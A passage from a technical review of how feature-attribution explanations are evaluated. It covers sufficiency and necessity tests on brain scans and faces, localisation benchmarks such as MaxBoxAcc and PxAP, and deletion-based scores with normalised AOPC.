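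α matters in this experiment because the features were correlated, and the replacement values came from the distribution of the removed features given the ones that stayed. Keeping one feature therefore also gave information about the others. For an additive model, the sufficiency and necessity gaps are equal whenever the replacement values don't depend on the features that stay, so the difference between the gaps here came entirely from the data.

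The second table held census data on Californians, and a random forest predicted with about 81% accuracy whether a person earned more than $50,000. With limits of three and six, the patterns resembled those in the simulation, but with a limit of nine, the best subset changed in much the same way as with a limit of three. The effect of subset size on the conflict between the two tests thus varies between datasets.

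### Twenty brain scans

The first image experiment used a collection of 752,803 CT scans, which expert neuroradiologists had labelled for the presence and type of haemorrhage. The researchers took 20 images that the classifier had marked as positive.

The images had so many pixels that the researchers had to relax the problem, letting each mask entry be a number between 0 and 1, the probability of keeping that pixel. They replaced each dropped pixel with the average value at its position in the training images. The objective combined the unified gap with a penalty on the sum of the mask's entries, to keep the mask small, and a penalty on differences between neighbouring entries, to keep it smooth. They optimised a separate mask for each scan and each value of α (0, 0.5 and 1), using 1,000 update steps with ten random draws per step.

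At thresholds above 0.1, only the masks optimised for sufficiency alone and the unified masks, which were optimised for both sufficiency and necessity, remained sufficient at a constant small size. None of the standard methods found necessary subsets. Masks optimised for only one property lacked the other, while the unified masks had both but were larger.

Below t = 0.1, many standard methods also did well on sufficiency. In the preprint, Bharti and colleagues describe these methods' subsets as smaller than the optimised ones, citing their lower values of −log(size). But a lower value means a larger subset, so if the reported values are correct, these subsets were larger than the optimised ones. This also fits the procedure, because a standard method's subsets are largest at the lowest thresholds. The small sufficiency gaps in this range are therefore not evidence of compact explanations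 and may be due to the extra pixels.

The masks show how sufficiency and necessity differ. Masks optimised for sufficiency covered one or two haemorrhages in a scan but never all of them. In one patient with bleeding in both frontal lobes, the sufficient mask marked only the left side. The necessary mask marked both sides, because the classifier could still detect a haemorrhage if either one remained visible. The two-dog photograph showed the same difference, but the stakes are higher in a brain scan, where a doctor who read the sufficient mask as a map of the bleeding would miss the bleeding on the right.

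On these scans, the necessary and unified masks were nearly identical. The theorem predicts this when the necessary set contains the sufficient one, as it approximately did here.

With all the bleeding masked in the scan just described, the classifier's output was about 0.64, the same as for the average training image. "Necessary" here means only that masking the bleeding returns the output to that level, and at the usual cut-off of 0.5 the classifier would still classify the scan as showing a haemorrhage.

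The low ceiling affects the scores. For a scan with an output of 1, removing nothing leaves a necessity gap of 0.36. If a method removed pixels that lowered the output to 0.10, its gap would be 0.54, which is a worse score despite the much larger drop in output. The gap is an absolute difference, so an overshoot counts as a failure. This could explain some of the standard methods' poor results, and a plot of the raw output after removal would show whether it does.

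Other definitions of necessity would give a different result in such a case. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) builds on the probabilities of causation from causal inference. The probability of necessity is the chance that, when both the cause and the outcome occurred, the outcome would have been absent without the cause. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that, when neither occurred, introducing the cause would have produced the outcome. If the outcome is "the classifier reports a haemorrhage", a fall to 0.10 counts in favour of necessity, but a fall to 0.64 does not.

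### A hundred smiles

The second image experiment used CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity portraits, at 256 by 256 pixels. The classifier was about 94% accurate at identifying whether a person was smiling, and the comparison covered 100 smiling faces that the classifier had labeled correctly.

This time the researchers trained one network to produce masks with a small sufficiency gap and another to produce masks with a small necessity gap, instead of optimising a mask for each picture. Faces are similar enough for one network to handle all of them, and the researchers add that optimising each image separately can overfit to spurious signals. That risk also applies to the masks for the brain scans.

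Many standard methods found sufficient subsets over a wide range of thresholds, with values close to those of the sufficiency network. As t rose, their subsets shrank and both measures got worse. Again, none found necessary subsets.

The necessity network did better on sufficiency than the network trained for sufficiency. Bharti and colleagues attribute this to size, because the sufficiency network's masks were smaller on average at every threshold, while necessary masks must include more of the features that reveal a smile. Part of the size difference may come from the training settings, since the penalty on mask size was 1 for the sufficiency network and only 0.1 for the necessity network. For the brain scans, all three kinds of mask had the same penalties, so the larger unified masks there are better evidence that passing both tests takes more pixels.

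To illustrate the masks, the researchers used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to fill in missing parts of the faces. The sufficient mask covered just the smile. When they kept that region and generated the rest, the classifier still detected a smile. But when they removed the region and kept the rest, the model generated a new smile, because the remaining features still indicated one. The necessary mask also covered the dimples and eyes. When they removed all of these areas, half of the generated faces had no smile.

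Half is a reasonable result for a test against a baseline, because a generator with no information about the expression should draw smiles about as often as they occur in the data. Some smiles can therefore remain even when the mask is necessary.

These pictures use a different replacement rule from the curves, which use the average image, and this affects what the gaps mean. The paper proves that the gaps describe information about the label itself if the classifier outputs the true probability of the label and the replacements follow the true distribution of the missing pixels given the ones that stay. Under these conditions, a small sufficiency gap means that the other pixels add little information, and a small necessity gap means that they carry little information by themselves. Replacing missing pixels with the average image does not meet the second condition, so the curves show only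 how the classifiers respond to that replacement.

### Why standard methods might miss necessary subsets

Every method reaches a necessity gap of zero at full size, so the standard methods' failure on necessity can only mean that their subsets were not necessary at the thresholds and sizes compared. A ranking that needs 15% of the pixels is much more useful than one that needs 90%, but both could look like failures in a plot that stops below 15%.

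One possible explanation for the gap between the two tests is that a method built around sufficiency may well do poorly on necessity, and vice versa. *SUNY* (Xuan, 2024) divides explanation methods by how they work. Score-CAM and Group-CAM measure the output when selected features stay, which matches sufficiency, while perturbation methods that change features match necessity. This difference doesn't fully explain the result, because Shapley values count a feature's contribution both when few other features are present and when most are. If either of two haemorrhages is enough for a positive output, Shapley values give them equal scores, and a subset that includes both is necessary.

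Scattered pixels may be a larger problem. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so if a method ranks isolated pixels highest, a haemorrhage can still be recognisable after they are removed. The optimised masks have a smoothness penalty that favours connected regions. *Uncovering BioLOGICAL Motifs and Syntax via Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* makes a similar point about DNA, where the meaningful units are contiguous stretches and methods that score each base pair separately often produce noise. To test whether scatter is the problem, one could smooth the standard heatmaps, or score whole regions, and repeat the removal test at the same sizes.

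The pattern also appears outside images. In *On the Impact of Neighbourhood Sampling to Satisfy Sufficiency and Necessity Criteria*, Pawar (2024) describes an earlier comparison of SHAP, LIME and DiCE (which looks for small input changes that would alter the prediction). None of the three explicitly identified the most sufficient or most necessary features.

### Optimised masks as competitors

The optimised masks have an advantage because the researchers trained them to minimise the same gaps that the comparison measures. For the brain scans, training and testing also used the same images, classifier and average-image replacement. The masks' good results mainly confirm that the optimisation worked, and do not show that the masks would also do best with another replacement rule or on another measure of quality.

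They do prove, however, that small necessary subsets exist for these images and that the standard methods missed them. Without that proof, a reader could suppose that the classifiers spread their evidence too widely for any small subset to be necessary. Finding these subsets takes a lot of computation for the scans, because 1,000 steps with ten draws each require at least 10,000 altered copies of every image.

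The constant size of the masks is weaker evidence. Because the subsets are nested, a mask can stay the same size as t rises only if few pixels have scores between the thresholds, so the optimised masks must consist almost entirely of very high and very low scores. Rounding any method's scores to 0 or 1 would make its mask size just as constant without improving its choice of pixels. A nearly binary mask also gives little information about which of its pixels matter most, so its size curve effectively has one point.

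A fairer comparison would start from that point by counting the pixels in each image's optimised mask, taking the same number from the top of each standard ranking, and comparing the gaps. Repeating the optimisation with stronger and weaker size penalties would add further points. Reading the sizes off at each threshold is only a rough substitute, because the reported sizes are averages over images.

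The replacement rule is worth testing separately. Pawar found that the set of samples explanation methods use influenced how well their rankings agreed with measures of sufficiency and necessity. When the average image is the only replacement, the missing pixels in each thresholded mask are filled in just one way. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, show that a single sample can mislead in a related problem. They look for a region of inputs where the model gives a certain range of outputs that it doesn't give outside the region. When they drew only one input from inside the region and one from outside, even wrong regions could get high scores. With more draws, the score peaked sharply near the right region.

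Chen and colleagues also combine the two properties differently. They multiply the share of inside samples with the intended output by the share of outside samples without it, so a region scores zero if either share is zero. The unified gap is a weighted sum, so a smaller gap in one property can offset a larger gap in the other. At α = 0.5, for example, gaps of 0 and 0.2 give the same total as gaps of 0.1 and 0.1.

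The samples are small as well, particularly the 20 scans. Testing all methods on the same images makes the comparison more precise than separate samples would, but an average of logarithms over 20 images can still depend on a few near-perfect results. The samples also exclude scans classified as healthy and faces that were misclassified, although users may most want explanations for errors.

Both experiments use the same network design, ResNet18. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, argue that testing on a single model family or dataset limits how far conclusions generalise. Their benchmark covers 11 attribution methods on three architectures, with ImageNet and ten medical datasets. Four methods failed on two ResNet18 classifiers, which is a good reason to run the removal test on other architectures and datasets, but not enough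 to establish that attribution methods in general cannot find necessary subsets.

Neither gap shows whether a model relies on the right part of a scan. Bharti and colleagues acknowledge that a model may rely on features that people would not consider important, and suggest comparing the subsets with expert judgement. The labels in their scan collection record whether a haemorrhage is present and its type, but for this comparison someone also has to mark where it is.

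## Finding objects and skin lesions: thresholds judged against marked regions

Once an expert has marked the object in an image, an experimenter can compare the marked region with a thresholded attribution map. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which divides the number of pixels in both regions by the number in at least one of them. It ranges from 0 for regions that share no pixels to 1 for identical regions. If the subset contains the whole image, its IoU is only the fraction of the image that the object covers, so IoU doesn't reward ever-larger subsets the way the sufficiency and necessity gaps do.

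Computer vision researchers have long made such comparisons in weakly supervised object localisation. A classifier learns only from labels such as "duck", and its score map must show where the duck is. The standard baseline is class activation mapping (CAM), a 2016 method that weights the grids of activations in the last convolutional layer by the classifier's weights for the chosen class. Grad-CAM extends it to other network designs.

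### A fixed cut-off of 0.2

CAM's developers divided each map by its highest score, kept every pixel that scored at least 0.2, and drew a box around them. Several later papers reused the cut-off. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, argued that using a fixed cut-off favoured some methods over others and that much of the field's apparent progress was not real.

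CAM tends to highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, such as the duck's head. Most of its successors try to spread the scores over the whole object. Hide-and-Seek (HaS) hides random patches of the training images, ACoL and ADL erase the highest-scoring regions, and CutMix pastes in patches from other images. SPG trains the network with foreground and background masks built from the network's own activations. Papers on these methods reported gains from 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet.

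A map with more evenly spread scores keeps more pixels at a threshold of 0.2, so its box covers more of the duck. CAM might produce an equally good box at a lower threshold. When Choe and colleagues used the best threshold for each method, the boxes differed much less in quality.

### MaxBoxAcc and PxAP

They proposed two measures that do not depend on a preset threshold. The first is for images with marked boxes. For a threshold t, the experimenter draws the tightest box around the largest connected piece of the thresholded map. Then

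BoxAcc(t) = share of images in which this box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the marked box

MaxBoxAcc = the highest BoxAcc(t) over all t

Each method gets its own threshold, but must use it for every image in the test set.

The second measure, pixel average precision (PxAP), is for images in which someone has marked the object's exact outline. It pools the pixels of all the test images. At each threshold, precision is the share of the selected pixels that belong to an object, and recall is the share of all object pixels that the threshold selects. Lowering t from its highest value raises recall in steps, and

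PxAP = sum over the steps of precision × increase in recall

PxAP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A map that ranks every object pixel in the test set above every background pixel has a PxAP of 1.

Choe and colleagues retrained CAM and the five later methods with three network designs on CUB, ImageNet and OpenImages. For each method, they tried 30 random training settings and chose among them using the same small set of marked images. An extended version of the paper, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), repeated the comparison with revised measures. MaxBoxAccV2 averages over required IoUs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and considers all the connected pieces, and the new PxAP averages over classes. The table gives CAM's mean score in per cent and each later method's difference from it.

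| Method | First version | Revised measures | Revised measures, dividing by the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.8 | 64.5 | 65.7 |
| HaS | +0.2 | −1.4 | −0.9 |
| ACoL | −0.9 | −3.7 | −5.4 |
| SPG | −1.1 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| ADL | −0.1 | −1.8 | −1.6 |
| CutMix | +0.1 | −0.5 | +0.2 |

So four years of work had brought no clear improvement on CAM. The threshold was only one reason for the earlier reported gains. Many papers had also counted an image as correct only if the predicted class was right, so a better classifier could look like a better localiser. Some had also tuned their settings on the test images.

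A baseline that marks a blob in the centre of every image, ignoring both the image and the model, scored 52.3 in the first version. A second baseline, a network trained directly on the few marked images, scored 75.7, far above every method that used those images only to choose settings.

The extended version also tested general attribution methods on OpenImages, after blurring their maps to reduce noise. The mean PxAP was 60.5 for CAM, 57.5 for Integrated Gradients, 54.8 for plain gradients and 46.7 for the central blob. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored between 39.6 and 49.1 depending on the network, and its lowest score was clearly below the blob's.

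The new measures can detect improvements. *MinMaxCAM* (Wang, Oramasr and Tuytelaars, 2021) adjusted the weights that combine CAM's grids and beat CAM on all three collections with each of three networks, by up to 12.8 points of MaxBoxAcc. Researchers still use the benchmark. For example, *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) evaluates its bird maps with MaxBoxAccV2 and the original code.

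### Choosing the threshold with the answers in hand

MaxBoxAcc finds the best threshold by comparing the maps with the boxes in the test set. In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) objected that users of these methods have no such boxes, since the task is meant to be done without them. They proposed using existing tools to generate approximate boxes for separate validation images, choosing the threshold on those images, and applying it unchanged to the test images.

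Choosing the threshold on validation images instead of test images usually changes the scores little when the validation boxes are good, but it can change the ranking. Murtaza and colleagues compared four methods on CUB, all with ResNet50, and chose the training settings on validation images with true boxes. With the threshold that scored best against the test boxes, ADL came first at 75.8%, followed by HaS at 75.5%, ACoL at 74.6% and CAM at 70.4%. With a threshold chosen on the validation images, ADL fell to 72.7%, behind HaS at 74.7% and ACoL at 73.5%.

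Results are much worse with no boxes at all. CAM scored 29.4% when the researchers chose the model by classification accuracy and an automatic rule set the threshold from the map alone. A map can therefore contain a good box that a user has no practical way to find.

They also object to pass-or-fail scoring, because a box with an IoU of 50.1% counts the same as one with 99.99%, and a box with 49.9% counts the same as one with 1%. The developers of SAT, a method based on a vision transformer, reported a MaxBoxAcc of 98.45% on the bird images, which suggests the problem is nearly solved. In Murtaza and colleagues' own runs, SAT's MaxBoxAcc was 92.14%, but its mean IoU was only about 73%.

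Pass-or-fail scoring can also reverse close comparisons. On ImageNet, HaS was 0.3 points behind CAM by MaxBoxAcc and 0.6 points ahead by mean IoU. Murtaza and colleagues recommend also reporting mean IoU, which measures how well the boxes fit but still requires a threshold.

### Seven methods on 500 skin images

Aksoy (2025) tried to avoid choosing a single threshold by integrating over a range of them. The study used 500 photographs of skin lesions, 167 of them melanomas, and a ResNet-18 network trained to tell melanomas from other lesions. The seven methods were LIME, Grad-CAM, four versions of Integrated Gradients (IG), and XRAI, which adds up IG scores within regions of the image and ranks the regions. Aksoy scaled each map to the range 0 to 1, measured its IoU with the marked lesion at 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95, and computed the area under the curve of IoU against the threshold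 t.

The last column divides the reported area by the width of the threshold range, 0.9, to give the average IoU.

| Method | IoU at t = 0.3 | IoU at t = 0.5 | IoU at t = 0.7 | Reported area | Average IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.2784 | 0.2331 | 0.1483 | 0.1844 | 0.205 |
| LIME | 0.1565 | 0.1565 | 0.1565 | 0.1409 | 0.157 |
| SmoothGrad IG | 0.1980 | 0.1095 | 0.0536 | 0.1172 | 0.130 |
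| Grad-CAM | 0.1856 | 0.1266 | 0.0671 | 0.1146 | 0.127 |
| Blur IG | 0.1425 | 0.0785 | 0.0467 | 0.0979 | 0.109 |
| Guided IG | 0.1508 | 0.0788 | 0.0412 | 0.0968 | 0.108 |
| Plain IG | 0.0904 | 0.0422 | 0.0200 | 0.0606 | 0.067 |

The case against using a single threshold is sound, because the ranking changes with the threshold t. LIME ranks fourth at t = 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7, where it narrowly beats XRAI. Its overlap stays the same, but the other methods keep fewer pixels as t rises, and their overlap falls. A study that used only t = 0.7 would have recommended LIME, and one that used only t = 0.3 would have placed it below Grad-CAM.

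### Checking the arithmetic

Aksoy also reports that LIME's area is 10.0% lower than its IoU at each of three single thresholds. This difference arises because the area was not divided by 0.9, the width of the threshold range. An IoU of 0.1565 at every threshold from 0.05 to 0.95 gives an area of 0.1565 × 0.9 = 0.1409, exactly the reported value. The difference is statistically significant because the same shortfall affects every image. Grad-CAM's reported −9.5% at t = 0.5 likewise becomes +0.6% after the division.

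The division leaves the order of the areas unchanged, as well as their ratios, so XRAI still leads LIME by 31%.

Plain IG ranked last at all three thresholds, so the swing of 235.6 percentage points that Aksoy presents as a change in method rankings did not change its rank. The swing arises because plain IG's area is 32.9% below its IoU at t = 0.3 and 202.7% above its IoU at t = 0.7. Both percentages are relative differences, and the second is large mainly because its denominator is an IoU of only 0.0200. The IoU itself fell from 0.0904 to 0.0200, or about seven percentage points.

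LIME's overlap probably stayed constant as the threshold t rose because its maps contained only ones and zeros. The software may have already selected the most important patches. If the maps had kept different coefficients for different patches, the patches should have dropped out one by one, changing the overlap. If the maps did contain only ones and zeros, the study tested a single subset of LIME's patches per image and did not test LIME's ranking of them.

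### An area over t still depends on the scale

Integrating over thresholds removes the need to choose one, but rescaling the scores can still change the result, as in the ten-feature example. Suppose a lesion covers 20 pixels of a 100-pixel image. A map gives 10 of them a score of 1, the other 10 a score of 0.2, and the background 0. The IoU is 1 for thresholds up to 0.2 and 0.5 above that, so the area from 0.05 to 0.95 is 0.15 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.525. If the second group scores 0.8 instead, the pixels keep the same ranking, but the area rises to 0.75 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.825.

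For a given ranking, the area is largest when the map has only ones and zeros, with the cut at the best size. With a graded map, some thresholds select regions of a worse size. In Aksoy's results, LIME's area is 0.141. If SmoothGrad IG's maps had been nearly binary, with the jump at t = 0.3, their area would have been about 0.198 × 0.9 = 0.178, and Grad-CAM's would have reached 0.167. A steep rescaling could produce such maps without changing the order of any pixels, and LIME would drop from second place to fourth.

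PxAP would stay the same under that rescaling if it were the same for all images, because the family of subsets would not change. PxAP weights precision by the gain in recall, regardless of how far t moves. For the same reason, Choe and colleagues could give their central blob any width. Changing the width of a bell-shaped blob raises all its scores to the same power, which affects neither PxAP nor MaxBoxAcc.

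PxAP is still sensitive to rescalings that differ between images. For example, suppose one three-pixel image has two object pixels that score 1 and 0.3 and a background pixel that scores 0. A second has an object pixel that scores 1 and background pixels that score 0.5 and 0. Within each image, the ranking is perfect, but the pooled list puts a background pixel (0.5) above an object pixel (0.3), so PxAP is 0.92. Raising the 0.3 to 0.6 would make PxAP 1.

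Choosing between dividing by the maximum and min-max scaling has this effect because the lowest score varies between images. On CUB, CutMix was 1.0 point below CAM with min-max scaling and 1.1 points above it when Choe and colleagues divided by the maximum. If the aim is only to compare rankings within images, computing average precision separately for each image would remove the problem.

Summing the scores inside the marked region avoids thresholds but has the same weakness as Aksoy's area. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) reports the share of all attribution that falls outside the region, after capping the scores at the 99.9th percentile. Squaring all the scores would change that share without changing their ranking.

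### The size of the region and the size of the target

IoU depends heavily on size. If a predicted region is ρ times as large as the marked one, with ρ above 1, its IoU cannot exceed 1/ρ, however well placed it is. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, measured this ratio on chest X-rays with 984 marked boxes. At t = 0.5, CAM's typical box had 5.92 times the area of the radiologist's box, so its IoU could be at most 0.17. The ratio was 2.80 for Grad-CAM and 1.40 for PACE, a new method that multiplies the CAM map by a map of how unusual each patch looks.

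Qiu then changed the thresholds until the boxes had about the same area. For a required IoU of 0.1, PACE's lead over CAM shrank from 10.8 points to 5.0, so about half of it had come from box size. For a required IoU of 0.5, PACE trailed CAM at the shared threshold but led by 3.8 points at equal area. On a second collection of X-rays, PACE trailed CAM by 5.6 points at the shared threshold and led by 1.3 points after the adjustment, but that lead was not statistically significant.

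Overlap also rises with the size of the target, even for random pixels. Aksoy found that Grad-CAM's area rose by 269% from small lesions to large ones, and concluded that methods differ in how well they handle each size. But a random subset covering 20% of the image has an expected overlap of about 0.04 with a lesion that covers 5% of the image and 0.125 with one that covers 25%, three times as much.

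The simplest baseline is to select the whole image. Aksoy's large lesions each cover at least 84,880 of the 589,824 pixels in a mask, or 14.4%, so this baseline has an IoU of at least 0.144 with each of them. After division by 0.9, the average IoU on large lesions was 0.134 for Guided IG, 0.107 for Blur IG and 0.097 for plain IG, so all three did worse than the baseline when averaged over thresholds.

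Qiu's controls test position separately from size by keeping each predicted box the same size but moving it to the centre of the image, a random position or a shifted one. For an enlarged heart, a box the same size as CAM's at a fixed position met the lenient standard every time, so placing the box required no information from the image. CAM and Grad-CAM reliably beat the best control on only two to four of the other seven findings.

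The experts' marks vary in size too. On a second set of X-rays, two groups of radiologists marked the same findings following the same instructions, and one group's regions were typically 68% as large as the other's. If one region lay inside the other, a typical pair of expert marks would have an IoU of 0.68. Scores on such data should be compared with that level of agreement.

One fair way to compare rankings would be to keep as many of the top-ranked pixels in each map as the expert marked in that image. Differences in scale would then have no effect, apart from ties, and no method could gain by keeping more or fewer pixels.

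### Where the object is and what the model used

Even a perfect procedure of this kind only compares the map with the object's location. As *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out, annotations show where a target is, but there are none for the evidence a model uses. If a classifier uses the background, a faithful map will score low.

Choe and colleagues formalize this point. Suppose a map shows, for each patch of an image, the true probability that the image contains a duck given that patch. If water is a stronger sign of a duck than the duck's feet are, the water scores higher than the feet, so no threshold can keep the feet and leave out the water, even though every score is correct.

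A map can also score well without any connection to the model. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, studied a detector of AI-generated and AI-edited photographs. On the edited photographs, a blob in the centre of the frame matched their best map on pixel average precision, but deleting the pixels it highlighted did not reliably affect the detector more than deleting random ones. The marked regions were a loose guide to the evidence because they showed where an editing tool was supposed to change the picture. With one of the three tools, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside them.

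Qiu compared the maps for the same X-rays with the marked regions and with how the classifier's output changed when small squares of each image were covered. PACE found the marked regions most often at lenient standards, but its maps had the weakest correlation with the output changes. On one network, the correlation was 0.15 for PACE and 0.22 for CAM, and the order was the same on the other two networks. PACE's weak correlation follows from its design, because it multiplies two maps and one comes from a network that has no part in the classifier's decision.

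Training a model to produce better-looking maps can also improve localization without consistently improving faithfulness. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a brain-scan classifier to give consistent Grad-CAM maps when an image is flipped or cropped. The share of scans in which the map's highest-scoring pixel lay inside the tumour rose from 27% to 36%. On three faithfulness tests, which altered the image and measured the model's output, one score improved, one got worse and one stayed the same.

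Earlier research had shown that the type of tumour in that collection of scans can be predicted from parts of the image outside the tumour. For pituitary tumours, both versions of the classifier were over 94% accurate, but fewer than 13% of the maps had their highest point inside the tumour. The maps may be poor, or the classifier may be using the surroundings, and comparing the maps with the tumour's outline cannot show which.

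## Removing pixels and words in order of importance

An experimenter can remove features in order of importance and record the model's output at each step, instead of comparing a map with marked regions. The recorded outputs form the oldest kind of size curve.

### AOPC, deletion and insertion, and ERASER

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, divided photographs into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and ranked the squares by attribution score. Starting with the highest-scoring square, they replaced one square at a time with random pixel values. If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements and L is the number of replacements, then

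AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × sum from k = 0 to L of [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)]

averaged over the test images. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", the area between the falling curve and a horizontal line at the original output. The earlier and steeper the fall, the larger the AOPC.

The AOPC depends on L, the number of removals. For method A in the ten-feature example, the drops after zero to three removals are 0, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.75, so the AOPC is 0.44. It rises to 0.76 when all ten features are removed. The choice of L can also affect whether one method beats another. Method D scores 0.40 and method C scores 0.36 after three removals, but the two tie after four or more.

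Samek and colleagues stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, because they cared only about the order of the most relevant regions. Other image studies have stopped at 3.6%, 30% or 50%, according to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023).

Layer-wise relevance propagation had the highest AOPC on 5,040 images from each of three collections. Deconvolution, which projects a network's activations back onto the image, came second, and plain gradients came last. On one collection, whose images differed from the classifier's training images, plain gradients did worse than a random order.

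*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) splits the procedure into two tests. Deletion sets pixels to zero in order of importance until the image is black, and measures the area under the curve of class probability against the share of pixels removed, where a small area is good. Insertion starts from a blurred copy and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

Insertion starts from a blurred image because pixels restored to a blank canvas can form a misleading shape. An oval patch, for example, might make the classifier label the image a balloon. Blurring works badly for deletion because a good classifier can use the surroundings to predict what a small blurred patch contained.

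The paper also introduced an attribution method called RISE, which scores each pixel by the model's average output over thousands of randomly masked copies of the image in which that pixel stays visible. RISE came first on both tests with both networks, followed each time by LIME, Grad-CAM and a sliding grey window. With ResNet50, it scored 0.108 on deletion against LIME's 0.122, and 0.727 on insertion against 0.694. Its lead on deletion with VGG16 was only 0.003, about the standard deviation of its score over three runs.

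*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion. It prefers deletion because the altered images start close to the original, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary baseline. The paper's own method does best on deletion. For a linear model, *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that the best orders for deletion are also the best for insertion. In both tests, a feature changed early stays changed at every later step, so the largest contributions should go first.

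When features interact, a removal test can give the same score to a good ranking and a bad one. Wang and colleagues describe a model that outputs the larger of x₁ and x₂ and ignores x₃, with all three inputs equal to 1. Removing the features in the order x₃, x₂, x₁ leaves the output at 1 until the last step, and so does removing them in the order x₁, x₃, x₂. Both rankings therefore get the same AOPC, although the first ranks the irrelevant x₃ as most important. An insertion test distinguishes them, because restoring x₁ first brings the output back to 1, while restoring x₃ first doesn't change it.

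For text, *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combines seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. The benchmark measures agreement with those passages, as well as faithfulness through comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Each of these two faithfulness scores is the average of five results, for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens (*A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, 2022). This average is also called AOPC.

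Fixed shares make texts of different lengths easier to compare, but they work poorly for very short texts. The average document has 4,761 tokens in one ERASER dataset and 16 in another. One per cent of the longer document is about 48 tokens, but 5% of the shorter one is less than one token, so whether the test removes anything depends on rounding. Three of the five shares are 10% or less, so small explanations get most of the weight. DeYoung and colleagues did not consider the choice of measures settled and called their leaderboard a "results board".

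These tests are still in wide use. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the fact that they take little computation, since the model doesn't need retraining. However, researchers have changed how they process the scores. Some now adjust AOPC for the model's original confidence, and others for the range of values the model allows.

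### Why AOPC values from different models are not comparable

Samek and colleagues also computed AOPC at different stages of one network's training. It rose with accuracy, which they took as a sign that better networks produce better heatmaps. But a more confident network's score can also drop further when pixels are removed, so AOPC could rise even if the heatmaps did not improve.

In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025) found eleven papers at leading venues that compare AOPC between models, and showed why such comparisons can mislead. They compute AOPC by removing every word, one at a time, and averaging the drops in output. They remove the highest-scoring words first to measure comprehensiveness, where a high value is good, and the lowest-scoring words first to measure sufficiency, where a low value is good.

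Reversing a ranking therefore turns one measure into the other. For a given model and input, both measures lie between the lowest and highest AOPC that any order can produce. Edin and colleagues calculated these limits for four small models, each with four inputs equal to 1 and an output of 1.

| Model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
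| 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄) | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

In the top row, removing the inputs from the largest weight to the smallest gives drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. The same procedure gives an average of 0.90 in the next row. Both rankings are perfect, and the scores differ only because the second model relies mostly on a single input.

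Interactions affect the score even more. The worst possible order for the "and" model scores 0.65, which is higher than the best possible order for the "or" model.

The remedy is to rescale each score by its limits:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The paper's equation subtracts the highest value in the numerator, but its algorithm subtracts the lowest, which gives the intended range of 0 to 1. An AOPC of 0.60 becomes 0.40 for the model in the top row, 0.45 for the model below it, and 1 for the "or" model.

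### Finding the limits

For short texts, Edin and colleagues tried every order of removing the words. Twelve words can be removed in about 479 million orders, but many of these orders leave the same subsets of words along the way, so a program that stores its results needs to run the model on only 4,096 inputs.

For longer texts, they used beam search. At each step, it tries adding each remaining word to each partial order and keeps the B orders with the best running totals. One search looks for the highest AOPC and another for the lowest. For a text of N words, each search needs up to B × N² runs of the model. With 100 words and B = 5, that is up to 50,000 runs per search, compared with 100 for ordinary AOPC. On a modern graphics processor, this took about a minute for BERT, a small language model.

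A narrow beam can miss the true limit. In the "or" model, removing any single input changes nothing, so a beam of one chooses the first input arbitrarily. If it removes x₃ first, it next removes x₄ for an immediate drop of 0.3 and ends with an AOPC of 0.40, below the true maximum of 0.60. Normalised scores are then too high and can exceed 1.

A beam size of five was enough for four of the five datasets, but news articles from AG-News needed 1,000. Edin and colleagues suspect that in AG-News several words have to be removed together before the output changes, as in the "or" model, though they did not test this.

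### Which rankings changed

The experiments covered twelve language models and eight attribution methods. On short Yelp reviews, the highest attainable AOPC was about 0.8 for one model and 0.3 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be poor for the first model and close to the maximum for the second.

Normalising the scores changed several rankings of models on these reviews. DecompX, a method designed for transformers, had comprehensiveness scores from 0.22 to 0.61 on six models before normalisation, and from 0.61 to 0.84 after exact normalisation. The model originally ranked first rose only from 0.61 to 0.69, while the one ranked second rose from 0.51 to 0.84 and became first.

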